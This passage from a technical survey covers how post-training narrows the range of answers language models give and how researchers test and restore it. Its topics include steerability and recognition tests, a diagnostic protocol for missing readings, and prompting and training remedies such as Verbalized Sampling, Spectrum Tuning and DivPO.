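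The final reinforcement learning stage used checkable rewards without a KL penalty (β = 0). Any mixture of correct answers then scores equally well, so the objective alone doesn't determine whether variety will rise or fall. Sinha and colleagues' account predicts that it will fall. The Instruct model's results on GSM8K fit that prediction, since during this stage it lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's. But the Think model became slightly more varied on most tasks, and the models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all their variety. If this kind of training inevitably leads to collapse, these runs were too short to show it.

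Preference tuning could still be responsible for some of the loss during supervised fine-tuning. One of Think's two teachers was DeepSeek-R1, whose last training stage included preference-based rewards. If those rewards had narrowed the teacher's answers, Think would have learned the narrower range by imitating them, even though its supervised fine-tuning involved no preferences. Checking this would require training two copies of a base model, one on answers a teacher gave before its preference tuning and the other on answers it gave afterwards.

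## Testing whether a missing reading is lost or only withheld

A model that interprets Frost's "The Road Not Taken" as praise by default might still write a good essay on the poem's irony if a student asks for one. In that case the ironic reading is only withheld, and a sentence in the prompt brings it back. If the model keeps interpreting the poem as praise no matter what the student asks, the ironic reading is lost for practical purposes, and only more training is likely to restore it. Most users can't retrain the model, so they can't get a reading that it doesn't give on request. Developers also have a reason to check before retraining, because retraining can make answers worse, as it did when Kumar and colleagues trained a model to imitate human advice.

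Sampling more answers to the plain question can't show whether a reading is lost or only withheld, since a model could give fifty identical answers in either case. Dierking and colleagues therefore distinguish default collapse from steerability loss, in which a model becomes worse at taking a perspective when told to.

### Three tests

The cultural-value questions in their main experiment come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each offers two actions from opposite sides of one of six cultural dimensions from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede.

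| Dimension | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Defend your view against a team leader's | Defer to the leader's experience |
| Individualism | Put loyalty to the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty | Leave travel plans open | Fix the itinerary in advance |
| Achievement | Value relationships and work-life balance | Value career standing and earnings |
| Time | Favor nearer-term outcomes | Favor thrift and future benefits |
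| Enjoyment | Curb recreation that seems excessive | Welcome recreation for its own sake |

Both actions are reasonable, so a model that can't choose one of them when told to is missing a reasonable response. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each side of each dimension, for a total of 12 copies per setting. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, RLHF on Llama 3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. Throughout training, they tested the copies on held-out questions, including every question about work or family.

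The tests show the model a question with the two actions labeled A and B, and compare the probabilities it gives to the two letters, averaged over both orders:

- **Default answer.** The model gets the question alone. The score is the share of questions on which it favors the side it was trained toward.
- **Steering.** The prompt describes one side as a principle and orders the model to follow it, even against its own preference. A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the matching action for each side in turn.
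- **Recognition.** The prompt gives the same principle but asks which action fits it better, whatever the model would choose itself. Again, the model has to be right for both sides.

A model that ignored the instructions and always picked the same action would follow half of them, but would score 0% on steering because it would never follow both instructions in a pair. A model that guessed each time would score about 25%.

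### The effect of one-sided training

The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning. The last column gives the scores after recognition tuning, a repair that further trained the collapsed models on recognition questions alone. In the free-form rows, the model answered in its own words and a language model rated the answer's position from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully on the trained or requested side.

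| Test | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steering | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steering | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The 50% and 4.00 in the first column are averages over copies of Llama trained in opposite directions. Any initial leaning cancels out, so these averages don't show that Llama started out neutral.

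Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training updates. By the end, the model was steerable on only about 1% of the questions about work and family.

The DPO results show most clearly why default answers can't establish whether a reading is lost or only withheld. The trained side dominated GPT-4.1 mini's default answers at every KL penalty strength. But steering and recognition stayed above 80% with a strong penalty (β = 2), while both fell below 25% with a weak one (β = 0.05). Judged by default answers alone, the two models would seem about equally collapsed, although a prompt could still recover the other side from the model trained with the strong penalty and usually couldn't from the one trained with the weak penalty.

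Under RLHF, weakening the penalty from β = 0.2 to β = 0.001 raised the trained side's share of default answers from 52% to 92% and made steering decline faster. When the preferred answer was reversed on a quarter of the training questions to imitate disagreement among annotators, the share at β = 0.001 was still 93%, because the reward model had learned to favor the majority side almost everywhere. With 45% of the questions reversed, the share was 70%.

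Free-form answers changed less than multiple-choice ones. Near the end of supervised training, Llama picked the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question, regardless of the instruction. When asked to write from the opposite side, it scored an average of 4.89, down from 6.28 but still slightly on the side requested. A researcher using only the multiple-choice test would have concluded that the opposite view was gone, even though the model could still argue for it, less firmly than before.

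The free-form results for RLHF are also harder to attribute to pressure toward one side. Steerability fell as training went on, but a weaker penalty did not lower it further. It ended lower with the stronger penalty (4.31 at β = 0.1) than with the weaker one (5.38 at β = 0.001), even though the default answers moved much less with the stronger penalty. The judge also rejected about 31% of the answers at β = 0.1 as unusable. Some of the lost steerability may therefore be general damage from the training.

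### "Can't" and "won't"

Steering can fail because the model can't identify the answer the requested perspective calls for, or because it can identify that answer but doesn't give it. The recognition test separates these cases because its prompt differs from the steering prompt only in the task. Dierking and colleagues count a steering failure as "won't" if the model passes recognition on the same question, and as "can't" if it fails recognition too.

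Most failures were of the "can't" kind. Recognition usually fell at about the same rate as steering, and only a small share of the failures came from refusing to follow the instruction.

However, "can't" may be too strong, because a model could fail the recognition test while still understanding the principle. The models had learned to choose one side whenever they saw two actions of this kind, and they could be repeating that choice in the test, which also presents two such actions. Their final recognition score of 11% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that they often picked the same action whichever principle the prompt described. Llama also still leaned toward the requested side in its free-form answers, which suggests that some of the understanding survived.

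A model can also be steerable on a question where it fails the recognition test. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of the questions but passed recognition on only 76%, so on at least 12% it followed both principles without passing the test meant to measure whether it can identify them.

A second experiment weakens the link further. It repeated the supervised training with Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Steering fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on a similar set of religious questions gave the same pattern, although the test had only 50 questions.

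### Restoring recognition

Recognition tuning trains the model to match answers to principles, but not to adopt any principle. Even so, it raised steering from near zero to over 90% after a few updates, and the improvement carried over to questions about work and family. The default answers mostly stayed as earlier training had left them, so a developer could keep a chosen default and still let users ask for something else.

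The repair had side effects in some copies. Afterwards, one copy trained to favor short-term outcomes chose them by default on only 35% of questions. Another, trained to favor relationships over career, gave usable free-form answers only 21% of the time. On the political survey questions, the tuning raised steering to 66%, well above where it had started, and left the default at 90%.

Dierking and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steering. The two prompts are worded alike, so practice on one may have carried over to the other. A stronger test would train recognition in a very different format, such as sorting whole essays by outlook, and then check whether steering recovers.

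The experiments also do not show how often ordinary post-training makes readings unrecoverable. The training was deliberately one-sided and used only multiple-choice questions, and the researchers ran each setting once. They make no claim about deployed models, whose training combines many goals. But they cite evidence from the work on Spectrum Tuning, a training method meant to preserve variety, that released instruction-tuned models are less steerable than their base versions.

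### Steering models that people use

Ordinary post-training left some of Olmo 3's missing advice recoverable. Kumar and colleagues studied situations in which the human reply suggested that the person needed a constructive challenge. The finished model produced at least one such challenge in six attempts only 7.9% of the time. Adding guidance drawn from the human reply to the prompt roughly tripled this rate, to 22% or 23%. So part of the missing advice was withheld, but most of it didn't return even with guidance that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

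The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict which approach a situation called for from the model's internal activity before it replied. The probe identified 75% of the situations that called for a challenge, while the model's replies provided a constructive one in only 5%. This gap suggests that the model represents the need for a challenge without acting on it, though the information may lie largely in the wording of the post, since a probe that used only the representations of the input words did nearly as well across all the approaches (59.9% accuracy against 65.4%). A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

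Leading commercial models usually shift the values they express in the direction a prompt requests. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one scenario, a model might discuss a plan for total surveillance to prevent terrorism, first neutrally, then as a security official, then as a civil-rights activist. GPT-4o scored how strongly the answers expressed each of ten values. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest when the model spoke as the value's supporter, lower when it answered neutrally and lowest when it spoke as the value's opponent. Some values were harder to shift than others when the prompt cast them in a negative light.

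*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, May 2026) reports a similar result for politics. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Grok, rated their agreement with 70 political statements under 12 personas, from moderate to hardline. The persona explained about 88% of the variation in answers on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas that were far apart, but the model figure would have been higher if some models had kept to their own positions regardless of persona. Models refused only 1.19% of the time, so they rarely withheld an answer outright.

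However, a reading that returns on request in English may not return in another language. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that, in a test of trade-offs between government power and individual rights, Gemma 3 27B followed steering prompts consistently in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them in some languages.

Moving in the right direction is also an easy test to pass, since a model can pick "strongly agree" in character and still argue the view badly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had models argue with real people for or against a policy. Every model changed opinions substantially more when it argued for the policy, which was the more Democratic position. The models may have made a better case for that side, or people may have been easier to move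 in that direction.

Developers now test for some of this. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that pairs requests from opposing political viewpoints and checks whether the replies have equal depth, engagement and quality. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores ranging from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* scores unjustified refusals separately from one-sided coverage, which helps distinguish a model that declines to present a view from one that leaves it out. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, by Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, adds that a single steerability score can hide other changes in the text. For example, a model told to argue from loyalty might do so but also become blunter or less accurate.

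### A protocol for one dilemma

Before concluding that a model fails to follow a perspective, a researcher needs to know that it is answering the question at all. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave six small open models a moral questionnaire that included two control questions with obvious answers. The three models that passed the controls responded strongly to moral personas, while two of the three that failed barely responded. Some of the failing models still had average scores close to people's. One model passed with the answer scale in its usual order but failed when it was reversed.

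The following procedure applies the three tests, with a control, to the case of the employee who learns in confidence that her friend will lose his job. Suppose the model always advises her to keep the secret, and the missing reading is that she should warn him.

1. Write down the principle behind each reading without stating its conclusion, such as "friends owe each other honesty about things that affect their lives". If the principle included "warn him", the model could pass by copying it.
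2. Ask the plain question 50 times, each in a new conversation. This gives about a 95% chance of catching any reading with a share of at least 6%.
3. Ask for an answer from each principle 20 times, in the model's own words. Have someone who hasn't seen the instructions record what each answer recommends and how well it argues. Asking the model what different people would think is not a substitute, because a model can describe a range of views that its own answers don't show.
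4. Write five pairs of short answers, one for each reading. For each pair, ask which answer fits each principle, in both orders. A model that guesses will get all four questions about a pair right only one time in sixteen.
5. Using the same format, ask which of two answers mentions a house when only one does. If the model fails this, fix the format before interpreting the other results.

| Plain question | Steering | Recognition | Diagnosis | What to try |
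|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading appears | Any result | Any result | Not missing, though it may be rare | Draw more answers |
| Reading absent | Succeeds | Succeeds | Withheld | A prompt |
| Reading absent | Succeeds | Fails | Withheld; the recognition test is misleading here | A prompt |
| Reading absent | Fails | Succeeds | "Won't" | A differently worded request, then training to follow such requests |
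| Reading absent | Fails | Fails | "Can't" | Training, perhaps starting with recognition |

Steering may also work only partly, so that the model recommends warning the friend but argues for it weakly. A better prompt is the easiest thing to try, but the model may also need training on that reading.

To call a reading lost, a researcher also has to show that an earlier version of the model could produce it. If a base model or an earlier checkpoint is available, the researcher can give it the same dilemma, adding a few worked examples to the prompt if it is a base model. If the earlier version can't argue for warning the friend either, the model may never have learned to make that argument, rather than having lost it in post-training.

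## Recovering readings by prompting and sampling

Users and developers can try several remedies without retraining a model. These may recover a reading that the model can still produce but usually doesn't, though they cannot restore one it has lost.

### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature only requires changing a setting. A temperature of T divides the logarithm of the odds between two options by T, so going from 1 to 2 replaces the odds with their square root. In the Frost example with β = 0.1, the praise reading led the mockery reading by 58 to 1 after preference tuning. At temperature 2, the lead would shrink to about 7.6 to 1, and mockery's share would rise from 1.7% to 12%. That gain would be useful if the reading depended on one word, but in a real answer it depends on many, and a higher temperature makes senseless words more likely at every step.

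Raising the temperature helps much less when one answer has a larger lead. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. A's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability, was 14.75 higher than B's. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds, so A led by about 2.5 million to 1. At temperature 2, the highest the interface allows, A would still lead by about 1,600 to 1. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, which would also make most of the model's vocabulary likely.

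The instruction had widened the gap. Without it, the difference was only 6.5, or about 665 to 1. GPT-4o seems to have treated the 70% as a sign that A was the right answer, since it switched to B in every call when the researchers swapped the percentages.

Temperature has a modest effect on contested questions. When Russo and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, all ten models' verdicts on moral dilemmas moved closer to people's, by 0.03 to 0.12. Raising it further helped less. On a set of survey questions, Jang and colleagues found that going from 1.0 to 1.5 cut the error only from 0.479 to 0.463. The error here is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences in each option's share, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues also found that collapse persists at high temperatures, and they trace part of it to the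 chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, changes the request instead. It prompts the model to write five possible responses, each with a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. A variant asks only for responses with probabilities below 10%, to reach less common answers. If the user needs a single answer, a program can pick one of the five.

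The paper's explanation starts from a collapsed model, which gives the most probable output for any prompt. If the prompt asks for one interpretation of Frost's poem, that output is the most typical interpretation. If the prompt asks for five, a list repeating one interpretation would be odd, so the most probable output is a list of different ones. Also asking for probabilities leads the model to estimate how common each answer is, something it may have learned in pretraining.

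The table compares this method with a direct request and a request for a plain list. People rated the variety of the poems, stories and jokes from 1 to 4. The donations come from simulated conversations in which a fundraiser asks a person, played by a model, to donate up to $2 to charity.

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, rated variety | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
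| Stories, rated variety | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, rated variety | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Questions such as "Name a US state", share of valid answers found in 100 attempts | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Donations, mismatch with real people (0 is best) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Die rolls, divergence from a fair die (0 is best) | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

For jokes and factual questions, nearly all the gain comes from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well adds more for poems, stories and donations. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently tested simple questions with many correct answers and also found little benefit from the probabilities. It counted how many of the correct answers a model gave in 50 attempts. GPT-4o covered 90% with a plain request for all the answers, 84% when the request also asked for probabilities, and 69% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.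 Llama 8B covered 89%, 90% and 79% with the same three prompts. A user who wants several readings of a poem might therefore start by asking for a list without probabilities.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, which holds on average for its poems but not for its other writing tasks. On stories and jokes, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained at least as much from the standard prompt as their larger counterparts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

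The method's main drawback is a longer reply, but it can also lower quality. When a language model scored the poems for quality, the average stayed about the same, but scores fell by 7 points out of 100 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 5 for GPT-4.1. Quality also tended to drop as the researchers asked for more answers per call. On the factual questions, the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 96%. None of these tasks involved interpreting a text. The equivalent failure there would be padding the list with readings that the text doesn't support, and someone would have to check for these by hand because a poem has no answer key.

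### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang and colleagues studied why asking for a list works when repeating a request does not. When they asked GPT-4o to choose a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability, it gave the same number in 94.3% of 200 calls. It gave 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% when told not to pick 42.

They then tried seven corrections, including telling the model about its bias and showing it 20 well-distributed examples. When the model gave one draw per call, the average error over five target distributions was 0.52 with a plain request, and no correction brought it below 0.43. When they asked for a list of 20 draws, or for the probabilities themselves, the error fell to 0.03.

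In one attempted correction, the researchers told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. The model applied the rule correctly in every call, but the numbers it generated all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

The lists aren't really random either. GPT-4o arranged the 20 items in almost the same order every time, which suggests that it was building a sequence with the right proportions instead of making 20 separate draws. When only one answer is needed, a program can pick it from the list at random, because always taking the first item would bring the collapse back.

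Newer models do better in some cases. GPT-5.4's most frequent number from 1 to 100 came up in only 11% of calls, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time. The other five models the researchers tested could all describe the target distributions almost perfectly.

The researchers also tested 100 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. In the usual method, a model answers each question as 100 invented people with different demographic traits. This method's error against the real survey was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model stated what share of people would choose each option.

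Some simulations need a separate answer from each invented person. For these, Jang and colleagues devised Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, which randomly varies the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. It reduced the error by 21%, to 0.36, with the same number of calls. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

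At least part of the variety that paraphrasing adds reflects real disagreement, because the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68). The rest could be noise, since the method relies on models changing their answers when a question is rephrased, which shouldn't change anyone's opinion. The method can also help outside multiple choice. On five open-ended survey questions, paraphrasing alone multiplied the effective number of different answers by about 2.7 on average across four open models. It reduced variety in only two of the 20 combinations of model and question, the two where the answers were already most varied.

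### Letting the model accept or reject a draw

Another approach moves the first random choice outside the model. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) turns rejection sampling, a standard statistical method, into a prompt. A program tosses a fair coin and tells the model the result, the coin's odds and the target odds. The model then decides whether to accept the result, and if it doesn't, the program tosses again.

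Suppose the target is 70% heads. The correct procedure accepts every head and 43% of tails (0.3/0.7). Getting an accepted result takes 1.4 tosses on average, with one call to the model per toss. The model still has to decide at random whether to accept each tail, but its bias affects the result less there. If it accepted 63% of tails instead of 43%, an error of 20 points, the final share of heads would be 61%, an error of 9 points.

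This method cut Llama 3.1 70B's average error over 101 target probabilities from about 20 percentage points with direct requests to 6. Simpler changes were less reliable. Stating the probabilities of both outcomes halved Llama's error compared with stating only one, but the best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning helped only some models. *String Seed of Thought*, a prompting method listed in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), also brings in outside randomness by adding random strings to the prompt.

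Rejection sampling has limited use for readings because it requires knowing in advance what share of the answers each reading should get. With those shares, a program can simply pick a reading at random in the right proportions, and the model can write an answer that argues for it. This takes one model call per answer, plus one at the start if the model supplies the list of readings. The simpler method would still fail for any reading that the model can't argue for when prompted.

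### Personas and value profiles

A persona prompt tells the model who to be, and a researcher can vary the persona from call to call. Russo and colleagues tried two versions on the Moral Dilemma Dataset. One drew an age and gender from those that commenters had stated, and its average distance from people's verdicts was 0.29. The other inferred age, gender and political leaning from the forums where commenters had posted, and its average distance was 0.27. Both were slightly worse than the 0.23 to 0.25 that OpenAI's models scored with no persona. Jang and colleagues also found no improvement when they matched personas to the people who had answered each survey question.

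These personas probably fail because age and gender only weakly predict what someone thinks of a particular dilemma, and because the model tends to give each persona one fixed answer to a question. In the survey experiment, 57% of the persona-question pairs that the researchers repeated produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Personas that state an outlook can change the answers much more. Bućan and colleagues, for example, shifted models' political answers with personas ranging from moderate to hardline.

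Dynamic Moral Profiling, Russo and colleagues' own method, gives the model values instead of demographics. It works in four steps:

1. Count how often each of 60 moral values appears in people's explanations across the whole dataset. These shares form the base distribution G₀.
2. For each topic, such as family or work, fit a distribution of values Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. Its average here is G₀, and a larger α keeps topics closer to that average. The researchers set α to 10, so autonomy, with an overall share of 5.5%, would have a standard deviation of about 7 points between topics before any topic data come in.
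3. For each human judgment of a dilemma, draw a profile from its topic's distribution. A profile might contain three values with weights, such as honesty 50%, care 30% and autonomy 20%.
4. Put the profile in the prompt and ask the model to judge the dilemma in light of it.

The average distance from people's verdicts was 0.08, compared with 0.22 for the best alternative, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement in alignment. The diversity of values in the models' explanations, measured by normalized entropy, rose 13.1%, from 0.46 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 for people. The ten most common values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory brought no improvement, so the detail of the 60 values seems to matter.

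Some of this gain comes from the prompt itself, which names values for the model to use, so its explanations will naturally mention more of them. The profiles also draw on people's explanations of the same dilemmas used for testing. On the most divided dilemmas, the reported distance fell from 0.31 to 0.05, which is surprisingly low. If people split evenly and a model had a 50% chance of answering "acceptable", its 32 answers would still differ from an even split by about 0.07 on average, by chance. The method needs testing on new dilemmas before anyone relies on the size of the improvement.

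To set it up, a developer also needs many human explanations for each topic. Russo and colleagues point out that people who ask once see only one judgment, however well the full set of judgments matches human opinion.

### Panels of models

A panel draws each answer from a randomly chosen model. On the moral dilemmas, Russo and colleagues' panel had an average distance of 0.22, barely better than the 0.23 of OpenAI's o1 alone. At temperature 0, the panel and o1 tied at 0.29.

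A panel can add variety only if its members disagree, as the four tuned Qwen models did over the phrase about the cat. If ten models each call the same behavior acceptable in 90% of their answers, the panel will too. *Artificial Hivemind* found that models from different developers often give similar answers to open questions, so adding members may add little variety.

Panels look better when the goal is coverage rather than matching people's proportions. On OvertonBench, the eight models together satisfied far more opinion groups than any single model did. To get that benefit, a user would have to pay to run all eight, then read every answer or have a program combine them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* instead trains a router, a program that chooses a model for each question.

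### Whose probabilities they are

The probabilities a model gives need not match the views of any group of people. When Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 listed the US states with probabilities, the numbers closely followed how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages. *Verbalized Sampling* made this comparison because its method is meant to recover what models learned in pretraining. But web pages mention some states more than others for reasons unrelated to how many people would name them. Likewise, the probabilities a model gives for readings of "The Road Not Taken" might reflect study guides and graduation speeches more than what readers think.

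On survey questions, a model's stated shares can be checked directly against people's answers. GPT-4o's stated shares had an error of 0.22, less than half the error from personas, but that still put 22% of the total share on the wrong options. Even on the 25 questions where the stated shares were least accurate, their error was lower than that of the personas, at 0.34 against 0.49. Jang and colleagues warn, though, that nobody can verify the shares for a population without survey data. For an interpretive question, using the probabilities to draw out less common readings is safer than reporting those probabilities as public opinion.

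### Whether prompting can restore what training removed

Karouzos and colleagues claim that changes at the time of use can't address the collapse by themselves, and they cite research in which adjusting temperature couldn't recover variety lost in training. Results from asking models repeatedly for a single answer mostly support this claim, since temperature, demographic personas and instructions to be random all left most of the collapse in place.

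The claim is too strong when a prompt asks for several answers at once. In OLMo 2, an earlier version of the same model family, Jang and colleagues found that the error in drawing single answers grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the tuned model described the target distributions about as well as the base model did, so training had damaged its ability to draw from a distribution without removing its knowledge of it.

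*Verbalized Sampling* also measured the diversity of poems across the training stages of Tülu 3. The base model scored 45.4%. With a direct request, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after DPO, while with Verbalized Sampling it stayed at about 30% throughout. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling kept about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for a direct request. It seems to have prevented the further loss from DPO but only part of the loss from supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which Olmo 3 lost most of its variety on value questions.

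The 67% may overstate the recovery, because the model writes its answers in one list and can make each differ from the last, while the base model's poems were independent. The figure is also based on the distance between poems, so it doesn't measure how many readings of a contested question the method would recover.

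## Changing the training data and objective

A developer can change the examples a model imitates, the pairs of answers it learns preferences from, or the training objective, rather than relying on prompts. Most tests of these changes measured distances between texts or counted distinct short answers. Few counted different readings of the same text, so the measured gains are only indirect evidence that a model will interpret a poem in more ways.

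### Examples with the right spread

Taking supervised examples from many different models, as Karouzos and colleagues recommend, helps only if those models disagree. Simply adding examples can make a model less diverse, as happened in the experiments in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, where the models that fitted the examples most closely were the least diverse. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after tuning the larger models usually wrote less varied ones, probably because they could copy the narrow examples more exactly.

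Fine-tuning can also correct a model's variety if the examples are as varied as the answers the developer wants. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people by their collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If pᵢ is the share of answers that give reading i, then

C = Σ pᵢ²

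and the collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the people's. Suppose a class splits 50/30/20 over Frost's "The Road Not Taken", so that C is 0.38. A model that splits 90/10 has a C of 0.82 and a ratio of 2.2, which makes it too repetitive. A model can also be too varied. If 90% of readers agree about a passage and the model splits evenly between two readings, its ratio is 0.61.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On questions from three social surveys, three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratios of all four models close to 1 on every survey. For programming problems, the comparison was with the structure of human solutions. The ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them toward 1 from both directions. The programming result covers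 only programs that could be parsed.

They also proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of KL(people ‖ model). If that divergence is 0.01, the model's C differs from the human C by at most 0.1. A model that has learned the human distribution well must therefore have about the right amount of variety. A model trained on too little data can have too much variety or too little.

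Neither the ratio nor the effective number of readings measures which readings are common. This kind of fine-tuning also needs many human answers to similar questions, which exist for surveys but not for most poems.

Pooled preference comparisons hide who disagrees with whom. PRISM and Community Alignment, two collections of preferences from people in several countries, link each choice to the person who made it, so a developer can tell two opposed camps from a crowd of undecided people. The answers also have to differ, since annotators can't choose an ironic reading of Frost if every answer praises independence. But if the developer pools the judgments anyway and trains with β = 0.1, a 60/40 split still becomes 98/2.

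### Many draws from one distribution

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) assembled more than 90 tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as answering a survey, writing a poem in a set form, or drawing a number from a normal distribution. A training example usually starts with a description of the task and then lists many outputs in random order. Some outputs come with an input, such as the survey question. The model learns to predict only the outputs, and it sees the data once.

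When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it scores best by spreading its probability over everything that fits, in the right proportions. Each further output lets it narrow the range. For instance, given ten survey answers from one person, it can tailor its prediction of the eleventh to that person. The same training therefore rewards both variety by default and steerability.

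The researchers first tested ordinary instruction tuning on such tasks. The tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. On tests of general ability, which have one right answer, tuning lowered accuracy in only two of 24 comparisons.

They then applied Spectrum Tuning to three base models. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, the tuned models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy was mostly unchanged, with three significant gains and two drops. The table shows how well three versions of Gemma 3 12B predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gave to the person's answer.

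| Version | Accuracy | Loss | Probability of the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.1% | 1.50 | 22% |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 | 1.7% |
| Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 1.36 | 26% |

The instruction-tuned model was right nearly as often as the others, but when it was wrong, it gave the person's real answer almost no probability. When sampled repeatedly, it would therefore almost never give that answer, while the other models occasionally would. The Spectrum-tuned versions were also the best calibrated in nine of 15 comparisons, meaning their probabilities most closely matched how often they were right. Sorensen and colleagues report that the method often covered more of the valid answers and matched target distributions more closely.

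The main drawback is that Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a chat assistant. The training data contains no ordinary instruction-following conversations, and the models are trained to take a description and inputs instead of a user's turn. Instruction-tuned Gemma was also better at predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer (44.6% against 38.6%). To build an assistant, a developer would have to combine Spectrum Tuning with ordinary post-training, which might narrow the answers again.

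### Keeping the base model's plans

Annotation-anchored training, the method proposed in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it:

1. During pretraining, each document follows a short annotation of its content. A passage in which a Mrs. Sinclair leaves for the city has annotations that include "family relationships", "literature" and "departure".
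2. During supervised fine-tuning, an annotation comes between the request and the answer. Developers score the model on the answer but not on the annotation.
3. In use, the model writes an annotation first and then an answer that fits it.

If z is an annotation, x the request and y the answer, the aim is

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z), summed over all z

where R comes from pretraining and Q from fine-tuning. For Frost's poem, fine-tuning would teach the model to write a clear essay about irony once it had planned one, without changing how often it planned one.

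In the best case, models trained this way lost about a sixth as much diversity as models with standard fine-tuning. On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap between standard fine-tuning and the base model. The paper also reports a better combination of diversity and quality than standard fine-tuning.

This remedy acts at the stage where Olmo 3 lost most of its variety on value questions, but it is expensive because the annotations have to be in the pretraining data. A developer can't just add them to a finished base model. The protection is also imperfect in principle, because fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses to write annotations, so its plans can shift even though nobody scores them. The annotation also has to specify the reading. If it is only "poem, roads, choice", the praise and mockery readings share one plan, and fine-tuning can still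 favor one of them.

### Choosing rare answers over common ones

Developers who make preference pairs from a model's own answers usually choose the answer with the highest reward and reject the one with the lowest. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only this selection. Its method, DivPO, samples a pool of answers and scores them with a reward model. It chooses the most unusual of the answers with scores near the top and rejects the most typical of those near the bottom, then trains on the pair with the standard DPO loss.

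Suppose a model writes 100 answers about Frost's poem, 98 about praise and two about mockery. Standard selection might well pair a good praise answer with a bad one, which teaches the model nothing about mockery. DivPO could pair a good mockery answer with a bad praise answer, making mockery more likely.

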